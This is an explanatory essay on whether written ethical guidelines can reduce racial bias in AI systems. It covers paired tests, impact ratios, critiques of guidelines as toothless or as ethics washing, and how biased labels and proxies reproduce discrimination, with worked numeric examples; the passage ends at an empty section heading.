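# Can Ethical Guidelines Remove Racial Bias from AI Systems?

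## What guidelines, learned systems and racial bias are

Ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) are written statements of how people should build or use AI systems, or how AI models should behave. Companies, governments and professional bodies have published many of them since about 2016, and most include fairness or non-discrimination among their principles. Racial bias means that a system systematically treats, describes or affects people of different races differently in ways the task does not justify. It matters most where software helps decide who gets a job interview, a loan or medical care.

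People disagree about whether written principles can reduce racial bias in AI systems. Some think they can, because developers, courts and the models themselves can act on them. If so, bias should fall where a principle is specific and someone applies it. Others think the bias comes from data and design, which a written rule does not change. If they are right, bias should fall only when someone changes the data the system learns from or what its developers train it to predict.

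### How a learned system gets its behaviour

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote out one by one. A learned system gets its behaviour from data instead.

A firm that wants software to sort job applications might start with its records of 10,000 earlier ones. Each record contains facts about the applicant, called features, such as years of experience, college and postcode. It also contains a label, which is the outcome, in this case whether the firm hired the person. The program multiplies each feature by a number called a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the firm would hire the applicant. At first the weights are arbitrary and the predictions are poor. To improve them, the developer picks an objective, a formula that measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and the computer adjusts the weights step by step to reduce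 it. A common objective gives a penalty of −ln *p* when the firm hired someone and the program had predicted this with probability *p*. The penalty is about 0.1 for a prediction of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a prediction of 0.1.

In a learned system, people choose the records, the features, the label and the objective, and training computes the weights from those choices. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which governs hiring software in the city, defines the technology similarly. It covers techniques that produce a prediction or a classification and in which a computer at least partly picks the inputs and their relative importance. A feature can be a proxy for race, carrying information about race without naming it, as a postcode often does.

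A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, starts as a very large predictor of the same general type. The features are a stretch of text, the label is the word or word fragment that comes next, and the objective penalises the model for giving the correct label a low probability. Training on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which can continue a document but has no particular tendency to answer questions or follow instructions.

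In post-training, often called alignment, developers then train the base model further on examples of good answers, and usually also on comparisons in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) describes the base stage as training on naturally occurring text and the later stage as training on curated data that brings the model into line with human norms and preferences. The curated data can deal directly with race. In Olmo 3, a model family with public training data, about 5% of the 110,295 samples in the safety portion of one post-training dataset mention race.

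A prompt is the text that a user or a company supplies when the model runs. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it changes the output because the model computes its answer from the text it receives. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a prompt of a few sentences to turn general-purpose language models into recruiters. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager, read the job posting and the candidate's profile, and reply "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. It did not mention race, but a company could add an anti-bias instruction, such as a line forbidding the model to consider race.

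### Three kinds of guideline

Guidelines differ in whom they address, and the difference decides how they could have any effect at all.

Codes of ethics are written for the people who build and sell AI systems. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 prominent codes and found that 18 covered fairness, non-discrimination or justice. The codes ranged in length from 75 words (Microsoft) to more than 100,000 (the engineering association IEEE). A code can affect a system only indirectly, when someone reads it and acts differently, for example by dropping a feature, collecting better data, testing for racial gaps or refusing a contract.

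Other guidelines apply to the model itself. A developer can put a principle in the prompt, which the model uses to compute its answer. A developer can also use a constitution, a written set of principles for judging or shaping the model's answers during post-training, so that the principles influence the model's weights. Neither method requires an employee to remember the principle when a decision is made, but whether the model's behaviour follows the text remains an open question.

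Legal rules apply to organisations and carry penalties. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, whatever tools they use. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had a recent bias audit. Such rules pressure organisations through the threat of lawsuits, fines and bad publicity, but leave them to decide how to fix their systems.

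People use the word "guardrail" for laws, technical controls and company policies. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), warns of hiring systems without guardrails as part of an argument for civil rights law. An engineer who has "added guardrails" to a chatbot more often means an instruction in the prompt or a filter on the output, and a company's guardrails may only be an internal policy. Evidence that one of these works does not show that the others do.

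### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and stereotyping

Disparate treatment means treating otherwise identical people differently because of their race. For example, a recruiter might receive the same résumé under two names and call back Emily Walsh but not Lakisha Washington because of the race each name suggests. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes disparate treatment under Title VII as intentional. Researchers who test software generally ignore intention and check whether changing a person's race changes the decision.

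Disparate impact occurs when a practice that does not mention race produces worse results for one racial group. The standard example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required applicants to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that Title VII covers the consequences of a practice as well as its motive.

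In such a case, the complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the gap in results, not just that the gap exists. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial effect.

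The reach of this doctrine is now disputed in the United States. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, declared the EEOC's guidelines on the subject unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. On its reading, a practice is unlawful only if it reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court has for years treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) reported in August that the EEOC has also proposed to rescind its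 long-standing guidelines on employee selection. The legal dispute does not affect the use of disparate impact to describe what a system does.

Stereotyping means attributing a trait to a person because of their group. A model can stereotype without making a decision about anyone. For example, if it writes two stories from the same request and makes the boy called Jamal a basketball player and the boy called Greg a chess champion, it has stereotyped both. Stereotypes can also influence decisions. Wang and colleagues note that human evaluators with incomplete information about a candidate tend to guess the rest from the candidate's group, and that they guess lower for marginalised groups.

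### The paired test

The most direct way to look for disparate treatment is a paired test, which presents two cases that differ only in a signal of race and compares the decisions. *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, by Riach and Rich, traces the method to British sociologists of the 1960s, who sent matched actors to apply for jobs and housing in England. In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke replaced the actors with letters, answering job advertisements with pairs of equally qualified applications under different names. The encyclopedia entry *Correspondence Tests* lists John Robinson and Errol Gardiner among the names. Their study came 35 years before the work by American economists that Gao and colleagues credit with pioneering the résumé version. Letters avoid a problem with actors, who never match in every respect and who, if they know the purpose of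 the study, may behave in a way that produces the expected result, even unintentionally.

AI researchers usually cite the 2004 experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in answer to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They took distinctively White and Black first names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names that people did not reliably identify. They assigned the remaining names to résumés at random. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black names 6.45%. Most employers called nobody. Employers favoured the White names in 8.4% of all advertisements and the Black names in 3.5%.

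Bertrand and Mullainathan list several limits of their method. It measures callbacks rather than job offers. A name only suggests race, and some employers may not notice it. Many Black Americans do not have a distinctively Black name, so the result does not describe the average Black applicant.

This experiment is cheap to run on language models. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender but different names. They subtracted the callback rate for Black names from the rate for White names, in percentage points, so a positive number means an advantage for White candidates.

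In a hypothetical example, a model judges 1,000 pairs of candidates. It accepts both candidates in 400 pairs and rejects both in 560. In 30 pairs it accepts only the White-named candidate, and in 10 only the Black-named one. The callback rates are therefore 43% and 41%, a gap of 2 points. Only the 40 split pairs provide evidence about race, and they should divide about evenly if names have no effect. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, gives (|30 − 10| − 1)² ÷ (30 + 10), or about 9.0. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so the gap is small but probably real.

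The form of the question also affects a model's answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who varied only the name in hiring, lending and medical triage tasks. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Switching between rating and ranking the applicants had effects about as large as those of changing the names. A gap found with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

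### Selection rates and the impact ratio

Auditors of a tool already in use mostly work with real applicants, who differ in many ways besides race. They start from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants that the tool passes. Suppose the tool passes 100 of 200 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, a difference of 20 percentage points. The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the other's, or 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6.

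The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same data. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, the difference was only 3.2 points, but the ratio was 0.67 (6.45 ÷ 9.65). When success rates are low for every race, a small difference in points can mean that one group has a much worse chance.

Under New York City's rule, auditors divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. In the city's worked example, a tool passes 412 of 797 White applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), for a ratio of 0.84. If a tool gives scores instead of a pass or a fail, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Any such threshold is unreliable for small groups. The city's example includes 17 Native American women, of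 whom the tool passes 7, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had passed one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

A system can do well on a paired test and badly on the impact ratio. Suppose the tool that passed 50% of White and 30% of Black applicants based its decisions only on whether the applicant's college was on a certain list. Changing the name on an application would never change the outcome, so a paired test would find no gap, but the impact ratio would still be 0.6. Conversely, a tool that marks down Black-sounding names can have an impact ratio of 1.0 if the Black applicants in that pool are better qualified. Neither number shows whether attending a listed college is related to job performance, and without knowing that, nobody can say whether the 0.6 reflects racial bias.

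## The case that written principles can constrain bias, and the charge that they are empty

A tool with an impact ratio of 0.6 may or may not be biased, and the company that sells it may have little reason to find out. Supporters of ethical guidelines argue that once a company has committed in writing to fairness, someone there ought to investigate what causes the ratio, and outsiders can complain if nobody does.

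Commitments to fairness are common in AI ethics guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84, but 68 included justice or fairness, and only transparency appeared in more, with 73.

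A document could count towards the 68 without mentioning race, because Jobin and colleagues grouped several related ideas under justice and fairness, including equality, diversity, access to technology and the right to challenge a decision. Company documents mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or unwanted bias.

### From a principle to a requirement

The most modest claim for guidelines is that they help people know what to look for. The training objective of a hiring program does not include racial gaps, so a developer who pursues it faithfully may never calculate selection rates by race. A principle of fairness adds a goal that the training objective lacks.

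A goal such as "the system should be fair" is hard to act on by itself because engineers cannot check whether a system meets it. Supporters therefore put most weight on operationalisation, turning a principle into conditions that someone without training in ethics can check. For a hiring tool, a guideline might require the company to calculate each racial group's selection rate before release, explain in writing any impact ratio below 0.8 and publish the explanation. An outsider can check whether the company has done these things. The company can still choose how to close a gap, which supporters count as an advantage because a guideline that prescribes a technique goes out of date when the technique does.

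One set of guidelines breaks seven principles down into more than 70 requirements, including one for procedures against unfair bias that take account of the limits of the data. But a company could satisfy that requirement with a procedure that doesn't work. Requirements about process are easy to check but guarantee little about the result. A requirement about the result, such as a minimum impact ratio, guarantees more, but somebody must first decide which result counts as fair.

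Principles can also feed into standards and law. The IEEE, for example, built several technical standards on an earlier discussion document about ethics. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which draws on sources from 2018, holds that voluntary principles could help to reduce discrimination and give lawmakers ideas, though they are often too abstract to give detailed guidance.

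Supporters compare a possible standard for AI with the CE marking on products sold in Europe. For many products, the manufacturer itself certifies that the product meets EU standards on health, safety and the environment. A developer could likewise certify that its hiring tool meets a published standard on racial bias, and could face legal liability if the certificate were false. However, a manufacturer who puts a false CE marking on a toy breaks the law, and an inspector can test the toy. The marking is a good model for guidelines backed by a law and a test, but most of the 84 documents had neither.

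A published principle also gives employees, journalists and customers something to quote when a company breaks it. Hagendorff's example of staff influence is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a US military project, after employees protested. Hagendorff adds that a company may give way in such a case for an economic reason, fear for its reputation. Google published its AI principles only after deciding to withdraw, so the episode is better evidence for the power of staff than for that of written principles.

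### A guideline that the model can use

In all these arguments, a principle affects an AI system through people. A hiring program that scores applicants on a few features cannot take a sentence about fairness as input, but a language model can. This gives supporters of guidelines an argument that did not apply to older predictors. If a company puts a principle in the prompt or trains the model on it, the model may apply it in every case, including cases its writers did not foresee.

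Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes the argument at length. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to train them on a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. In January 2026 it replaced the list with an 84-page constitution that explains the reasons for the values it sets out. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues, points out that the document's main intended reader is Claude itself. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions but mostly prefers cultivating good judgement to giving the model clear rules, on the grounds that Claude is highly capable and that people trust experienced professionals to work without a rigid checklist. The company also uses the constitution to produce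 artificial training data and to rank responses, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

For racial bias, this argument rests on four premises:

1. The principle influences what the model computes.
2. The model interprets words such as "discriminate" roughly as the writers meant them.
3. The model can recognise that a case falls under the principle, even if nothing in the case mentions race.
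4. The principle affects the decision itself, and not only the explanation that the model gives for it.

Some general evidence supports the premise that written principles influence a model's output. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generally follow written specifications better than models that answer directly. Some developers use deliberative alignment, which trains a model to identify the written policies relevant to a request and reason about them before it responds. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in models trained this way back to the base model. That work concerns safety in general, but if racial associations behave similarly, a principle would have to compete with what the model learned earlier from ordinary text.

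*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts the traditional rules judges use to interpret statutes so that an AI system can apply them to its principles. One such rule gives specific instructions priority over general ones. If a prompt told a model not to disadvantage any racial group and also to prefer graduates of ten named colleges, a model following this rule would apply the college preference, even if that excluded most Black applicants. A different rule might give the opposite result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's point that rules of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but not remove it, because they are themselves written in general terms and need interpreting too. The paper suggests combining principles with varied examples, from which a model could learn what the principles mean in practice.

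Anthropic faced a version of this problem. It wrote a new constitution partly because Claude struggled to apply the company's earlier guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Explaining the reasons for a principle is a plausible remedy, but Anthropic's decision to try it is not evidence that it works.

The premise that a model can recognise relevant cases is the most doubtful one where race is concerned. A model that screens applicants may receive one profile at a time. If its callback rates differ by 2 percentage points, as in the hypothetical paired test, hardly any of its individual answers would look discriminatory. The bias shows up only across many answers, which the model never processes together. It could therefore faithfully apply a ban on discrimination to each profile and find nothing to correct.

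### Meaningless, isolated and toothless

The best-known attack on guidelines, Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), predates most of this work on language models. Munn argues that ethical principles do not meaningfully reduce the racial, social or environmental damage AI does, and calls them meaningless, isolated and toothless.

By "meaningless" he means that the key words are so vague that anyone can adopt them. Even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI in the name of sustainability. Fairness is also vague, and he adds that dominant groups have historically defined it in ways that preserved their advantage. A company can therefore pick a definition of fairness that suits a product it has already designed and claim to have met the principle without changing anything.

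Defenders of guidelines reply that general principles are vague because sensible measures of fairness can conflict. The principle names the value, and a more detailed requirement can then make the developer choose a measure, justify it and publish the choice. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, goes further and argues that some of Munn's criticism is misplaced, because people weigh principles against one another rather than following them like rules. Ratti compares principles to the clauses of a constitution, which give a general direction and leave communities to develop specific standards. As a precedent, Ratti cites the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out three broad principles for research on human subjects. But Ratti accepts that the criticism would be fair if someone offered an equally vague proposal as a method for building fairness into a system.

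The charge of meaninglessness is therefore correct for bare lists of values but not for guidelines with checkable requirements, and the lists seem to be more common. Only two of the 22 guidelines in Hagendorff's review contained any real technical explanation, and those two contained little. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) finds that guidelines still rarely explain in operational detail how to select data, align models or monitor them after release, which is where a developer could address racial bias. Researchers have tried to fill the gap with practical tools, but *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) cites a review that found most of them severely limited in usability.

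Making developers publish their choice of measure also answers only part of the complaint. Defenders say people can then decide whether to use a product built on that choice. Employers can, but job applicants usually can't choose which software screens their applications.

Munn calls the principles "isolated" because of the industry and education system in which people are supposed to apply them. He describes a technology industry with a record of sexism and racism, including a lawsuit in which workers accused a company of tolerating daily racial slurs and giving them menial jobs in a segregated part of a factory. He cites studies of computing degrees that treat ethics as an afterthought. A code of ethics for a single product comes too late to change any of this, and he concludes that unethical AI is "the logical byproduct of an unethical industry".

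Defenders of guidelines reply that they can deal with culture as well as products. Some require companies to involve people of different ethnicities in reviewing a system, or to build a workplace with little tolerance for unethical conduct. This reply is weak, because a company with a bad culture is unlikely to reform just because a voluntary document recommends a good one. Such recommendations aren't standard, either. In Hagendorff's sample of 22 guidelines, 7 discussed diversity in the AI field and only 3 discussed protection for whistleblowers.

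The charge of isolation, then, holds for many companies, but it doesn't establish the cause of racial bias in their products. Munn offers no comparison showing that companies with racist workplaces build more biased systems than other companies. A well-run firm with a diverse staff could still train a hiring program on biased records.

Critics who call guidelines "toothless" mean that a company faces no consequences for ignoring its own principles. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but the council would have had no power to stop a project. Defenders of guidelines largely concede this point. They say that guidelines need to be enforced through law, contracts or certification, and that the lack of penalties is not a flaw in the text itself.

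The charge is correct about voluntary guidelines, but they can still be useful because a text without penalties today can become the basis of a standard with penalties later. Munn himself wants lawsuits, fines and bans to back up accountability. In an interview with Mark Hansen of Columbia University, published by Hendrix (2022) in *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, he said that a professional code was not fruitless and was a good starting point if engineers agree on what each term means in their own work.

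Finally, Munn argues that guidelines do harm, calling them a dangerous distraction because they absorb money and expertise that could go to better projects. He gives no figures for their cost and no evidence that companies would otherwise have spent the money on reducing bias.

### Why medical principles had more force

Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, which have influenced how doctors behave. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) doubts that such principles will work equally well in AI, because AI development differs from medicine in four ways.

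The first concerns whose interests take priority. Doctors broadly share the aim of promoting their patients' health, and they have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the patient's interest. AI developers in private companies answer to their employers, and the companies answer to their shareholders. The people a hiring tool rejects are not the developer's customers.

Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals have led to new rules. The Belmont Report, for example, followed the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US government researchers withheld treatment from Black men for decades. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared history. Mittelstadt describes the codes of their main professional associations as short and theoretical, with few specific norms of behaviour.

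Medicine also relies on tested methods to put its principles into practice. Ethics committees, professional boards and precedents from earlier cases help to settle what a principle requires on a particular ward. In technology, researchers have developed methods for considering values during design, but have tried them mostly in universities. These methods bring ethical questions and affected people into the process, but they can't easily show how far the finished product reflects a given value.

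The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose their licence to practise. Most software developers don't need a licence, so expulsion from a professional association doesn't stop them from working.

Mittelstadt supports the point about accountability with a review of studies of professional codes in general. Having a code did not by itself have a detectable effect on unethical behaviour, but codes did have an effect when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. A separate experiment found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, made little difference to software developers' decisions. These findings count against relying on publication alone, but they support the more careful case for guidelines, which has always included enforcement.

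The comparison with medicine weakens the case for principles less on racial bias than on some other problems. In US hiring, Title VII gives non-discrimination a legal backing that "human dignity" lacks. But the legal duty falls mainly on the employer, not on the engineer who chose the label. Mittelstadt, who argues that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI, recommends closing such gaps by documenting data sets, auditing systems independently and licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as police facial recognition.

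### Ethics washing

Critics also accuse companies of publishing principles as ethics washing, which means adopting the language of ethics to improve a company's reputation or discourage regulation without changing what the company does. Harcourt, in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, compares it to getting "a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor" and calls the result a meaningless kitemark, after the British symbol for certified goods. The supporters' comparison with the CE marking fails in the same way if nobody checks the product.

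Hagendorff concludes that guidelines usually do not affect decisions in AI development. Companies still have reasons to write them. A voluntary code suggests to legislators that the industry can govern itself, and it can calm public criticism while the criticised practice continues. Mittelstadt observes that developers give up nothing by signing up to a code without enforceable duties, and can gain trust immediately. These incentives make ethics washing likely, but they do not prove it in any particular case, because an honest company with a weak code would look much the same from outside.

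Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that OpenAI had published on its website up to July 2025 and found any form of the word "ethics" in only 16 (3.8%). In 2024 the articles used "ethics" 7 times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. The article that used the word most announced a new compliance officer, whose previous job title had included it. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them used the word in the text. The word was more common in the company's research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 that the researchers reviewed.

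Wilfley and colleagues discuss ethics washing in connection with these results, but word counts are poor evidence of it, because a company can reduce racial bias while calling the work safety, or write often about ethics and do nothing. OpenAI rarely uses the word "ethics", which fits badly with the simplest version of the charge, since a company that wanted to profit from talk of ethics would presumably talk about it more. The study better supports the narrower claim that OpenAI mostly presents its responsibilities as matters of safety and risk.

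Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, proposes a different explanation, based on governance documents, public statements and reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. In "ethics suppression", a company has real procedures for ethical review, but the reviewers lose influence as competition increases, even if everyone involved is sincere. Deadlines leave the reviewers less time, responsibility gets divided among departments, and they can advise against a release but can't stop it.

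Public exposure might shame a company that is only pretending, whereas a company with sincere but powerless reviewers needs to give them a veto. Frimpong's evidence is suggestive at most. The study covered companies already under intense competitive pressure and relied on public documents, so it cannot show how much influence the reviewers would have had in a less competitive market. It also did not measure whether any product became more racially biased.

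### Missing force and missing causes

Most of the criticisms so far are that guidelines lack force, either because nobody has to obey them or because those who want to obey have no power. A different objection is that bias comes from data and design, which could be true even if everyone obeyed the guidelines.

Suppose a company trains a hiring program on 10,000 old applications. Its engineers know that past recruiters favoured White applicants and that the label "hired" reflects this. They could build a better label from later job performance, but this would take six months, and the company's code of ethics carries no penalties. The managers release the program as it is. A large enough fine might have made the company build the better label.

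The second company takes its code seriously. Its ethics reviewers can block a release, and its managers would face heavy fines for discrimination. They order the engineers to remove race from the data and never use it. The engineers comply, but they train the program on the same label, and it learns to use colleges and postcodes as proxies for race. The program still reproduces much of the old preference. A larger fine would help only if it led someone to look for the cause and change the label or the features.

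The two objections can both apply to one system, and critics often treat them as one. Munn mainly argues that principles are weak, but his practical suggestions include a collection of face images balanced by gender and skin type, and "datasheets" that record a data set's origin and limits. Hagendorff also praises datasheets, and says technical work has improved AI systems in areas that include anti-discrimination. The two disagree about how much such work can settle. Munn holds that no technical measure can determine what fairness requires after a history of unequal treatment.

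Supporters of guidelines can accept that bias comes from the data and still argue that guidelines should cover data in enough detail for developers to act on. Some of the documents that Jobin and colleagues surveyed already called for accurate, complete and diverse training data, although collecting more data about minorities can conflict with the privacy requirements in the same documents.

A developer who reads that the old hiring records are biased can replace them, but a model given the same sentence in a prompt has already learned from its training data. Supporters of a constitution or an anti-bias instruction therefore have to show that text supplied later can counteract what the model learned earlier, including associations that nobody wrote down as a rule.

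## The case that bias comes from data and design

A learned system can have a racial preference that nobody wrote into it. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) concluded that a solution would take more than "best efforts to stamp out prejudice and bias". In a statement to the EEOC, they described how data-driven decisions can discriminate unintentionally. If that is right, a guideline that appeals to developers' good intentions will achieve little where their intentions are already good.

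The idea is older than today's machine learning systems. In *Bias in Computer Systems*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) defined a biased system as one that systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they classified bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society and enters through the people and institutions that build the system. Technical bias comes from technical choices and limits. Emergent bias appears only after people start using the system, often because the users differ from those the designers had in mind. One of their examples was airline reservation software that listed connecting flights on a single airline above those that required a change of airline, which hurt carriers that flew only part of a route. The software did not learn from data, so biased data cannot be the only source of bias.

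Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, divide the process more finely for machine learning systems, identifying seven sources of harm that range from the history recorded in the data to the way people use the finished product. Critics of guidelines can argue that each source will keep causing harm, whatever a company's code of ethics says, until someone changes the part of the system responsible.

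### Past discrimination recorded as the right answer

In a hiring program, the label "hired" records what recruiters did, and training treats it as the correct answer. Suppose a firm trained a program on the callbacks from the Boston and Chicago résumé experiment. The names were assigned at random, so they carried no information about ability, but they would still help predict callbacks because employers favoured résumés with White-sounding names. The program would therefore learn to give the names some weight.

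Ordinary testing would not expose the problem. Developers usually set aside some of the records and check whether the program's predictions match the labels. Those labels come from the same employers, so a program that reproduced their preference would score slightly better than one that ignored it.

Barocas and Selbst describe how St George's Hospital in London built a program to sort medical school applicants based on its earlier admissions decisions. Those decisions had favoured other applicants over women and ethnic minorities with equal credentials, and the program continued the practice.

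Data can cause harm even when they describe the world correctly, because the world itself can be the problem. Suresh and Guttag call this "historical bias." Their example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a computer derives from large collections of text to represent the meanings of words. Embeddings trained on text from a particular decade reflect that decade's biases about women and ethnic minorities. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) extends the point to chatbots and argues that harmful bias follows from how developers currently design such models. A base model's training objective does not distinguish frequently repeated stereotypes from frequently repeated facts.

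### A label that measures the wrong thing

Sometimes the label is a convenient substitute for something nobody recorded directly. A court may want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its data show only arrests. Suresh and Guttag call the resulting error "measurement bias". It can arise when the label oversimplifies a complex idea, as when a college uses grades to measure success, or when the measurement works differently for different groups. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. Suresh and Guttag apply this to COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American courts and that wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. In medicine, a recorded diagnosis is a poor measure of illness in groups that doctors underdiagnose.

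Collecting more data doesn't help if the new data contain the same error. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues at a hospital. One builds a program to detect heart attacks, finds that it misses many of them in women, and improves it by adding more records of women who had heart attacks. The other builds a program to rate job applicants, using ratings that people gave to earlier résumés. It rates women lower than men, and adding more women's résumés changes nothing. The first program had too few examples of women, but the second had already learned the raters' opinion of women, and the added résumés reflected the same opinion. The same reasoning applies to race.

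### A worked example: deleting race from the data

The numbers in this example are invented. A health insurer runs a programme that gives extra care to very sick patients. It has no direct data on how much care each patient will need, so it trains a system to predict next year's spending on each patient and offers a place to everyone whose predicted spending is at least $6,000.

The insurer covers 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients, and the two groups are equally sick. But Black patients find it harder to get appointments, so the insurer spends $1,500 a year on them per chronic condition, compared with $2,000 for White patients.

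| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Yearly spending, White patient | Yearly spending, Black patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 500 | up to $2,000 | up to $1,500 |
| 2 | 200 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | 150 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | 100 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | 50 | $10,000 | $7,500 |

Each patient's costs stay the same from year to year, and the system uses last year's spending as a feature, so it predicts next year's spending perfectly. White patients qualify with three conditions and Black patients with four. The insurer therefore offers places to 300 White patients and 150 Black patients, an impact ratio of 0.5.

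The insurer's code of ethics forbids the use of race, so the engineers delete race from the data. The system still predicts $4,500 for anyone who spent $4,500 last year, so every prediction stays the same. Although the engineers have fully obeyed the rule, a White patient with three conditions still gets a place and a Black patient with the same three conditions still does not. A paired test would find no gap, and an audit comparing predicted with actual spending would find no errors for either group. With a hundred times as many patients, the ratio would still be 0.5.

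A broader rule might also forbid proxies for race. If the engineers deleted last year's spending too and kept only the number of conditions, the system's best prediction would be the average of the two groups, $1,750 per condition. Patients of either race would then qualify with four conditions, and the gap would disappear. But the system would predict $7,000 for every patient with four conditions, which is $1,000 too low for the White patients and $1,000 too high for the Black patients. Engineers trying to predict spending accurately would have a reason to put last year's spending back. The broader rule also works only if someone recognises last year's spending as a proxy, and if doctors diagnose chronic conditions equally well in both groups.

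Changing the label deals with the cause. If the system predicted the number of chronic conditions and the insurer offered places to everyone with a predicted three or more, 30% of each group would qualify, even with race and last year's spending still in the data. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same fault in a real health-care algorithm, whose label recorded cost instead of need.

### Why proxies are hard to forbid

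Researchers call leaving race out of the inputs "blindness". *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) describes it as perhaps the simplest attempt to prevent discrimination and notes that few researchers favour it. The legal scholar Cofone also considers blocking attributes such as race ineffective and proposes altering the data before training to prevent disparate impact.

A ban on proxies needs a threshold for how closely a feature must be related to race. Many features useful for a decision have some relation to race, because income, housing and schooling do. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls these "redundant encodings" and sees no obvious way to decide how strong the relation must be to be a worry. There is also no obvious test of when a feature is relevant enough to keep anyway. For example, a postcode may contribute little to a hiring decision, but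 last year's spending is the best predictor the insurer has.

Developers who are unsure which data a model needs often include everything. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports on research by Nyarko and two Harvard colleagues into this "kitchen sink" approach, which assumes that extra data can't hurt. They object that risk models usually don't measure what they are meant to measure. If a model is trained on arrest records, adding a defendant's neighbourhood may improve its predictions mainly because the neighbourhood shows where the police patrol. The model would then be better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

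This also makes auditing harder, because the insurer can check predictions against spending but not against need, which it doesn't record. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, examine how far a substitute label can support conclusions about fairness in what it stands for. They propose causal criteria and test them on simulations and synthetic health insurance data. To use them, an auditor needs to know something about how the label was produced, which the data alone may not show.

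### Too few examples, and an objective that rewards the average

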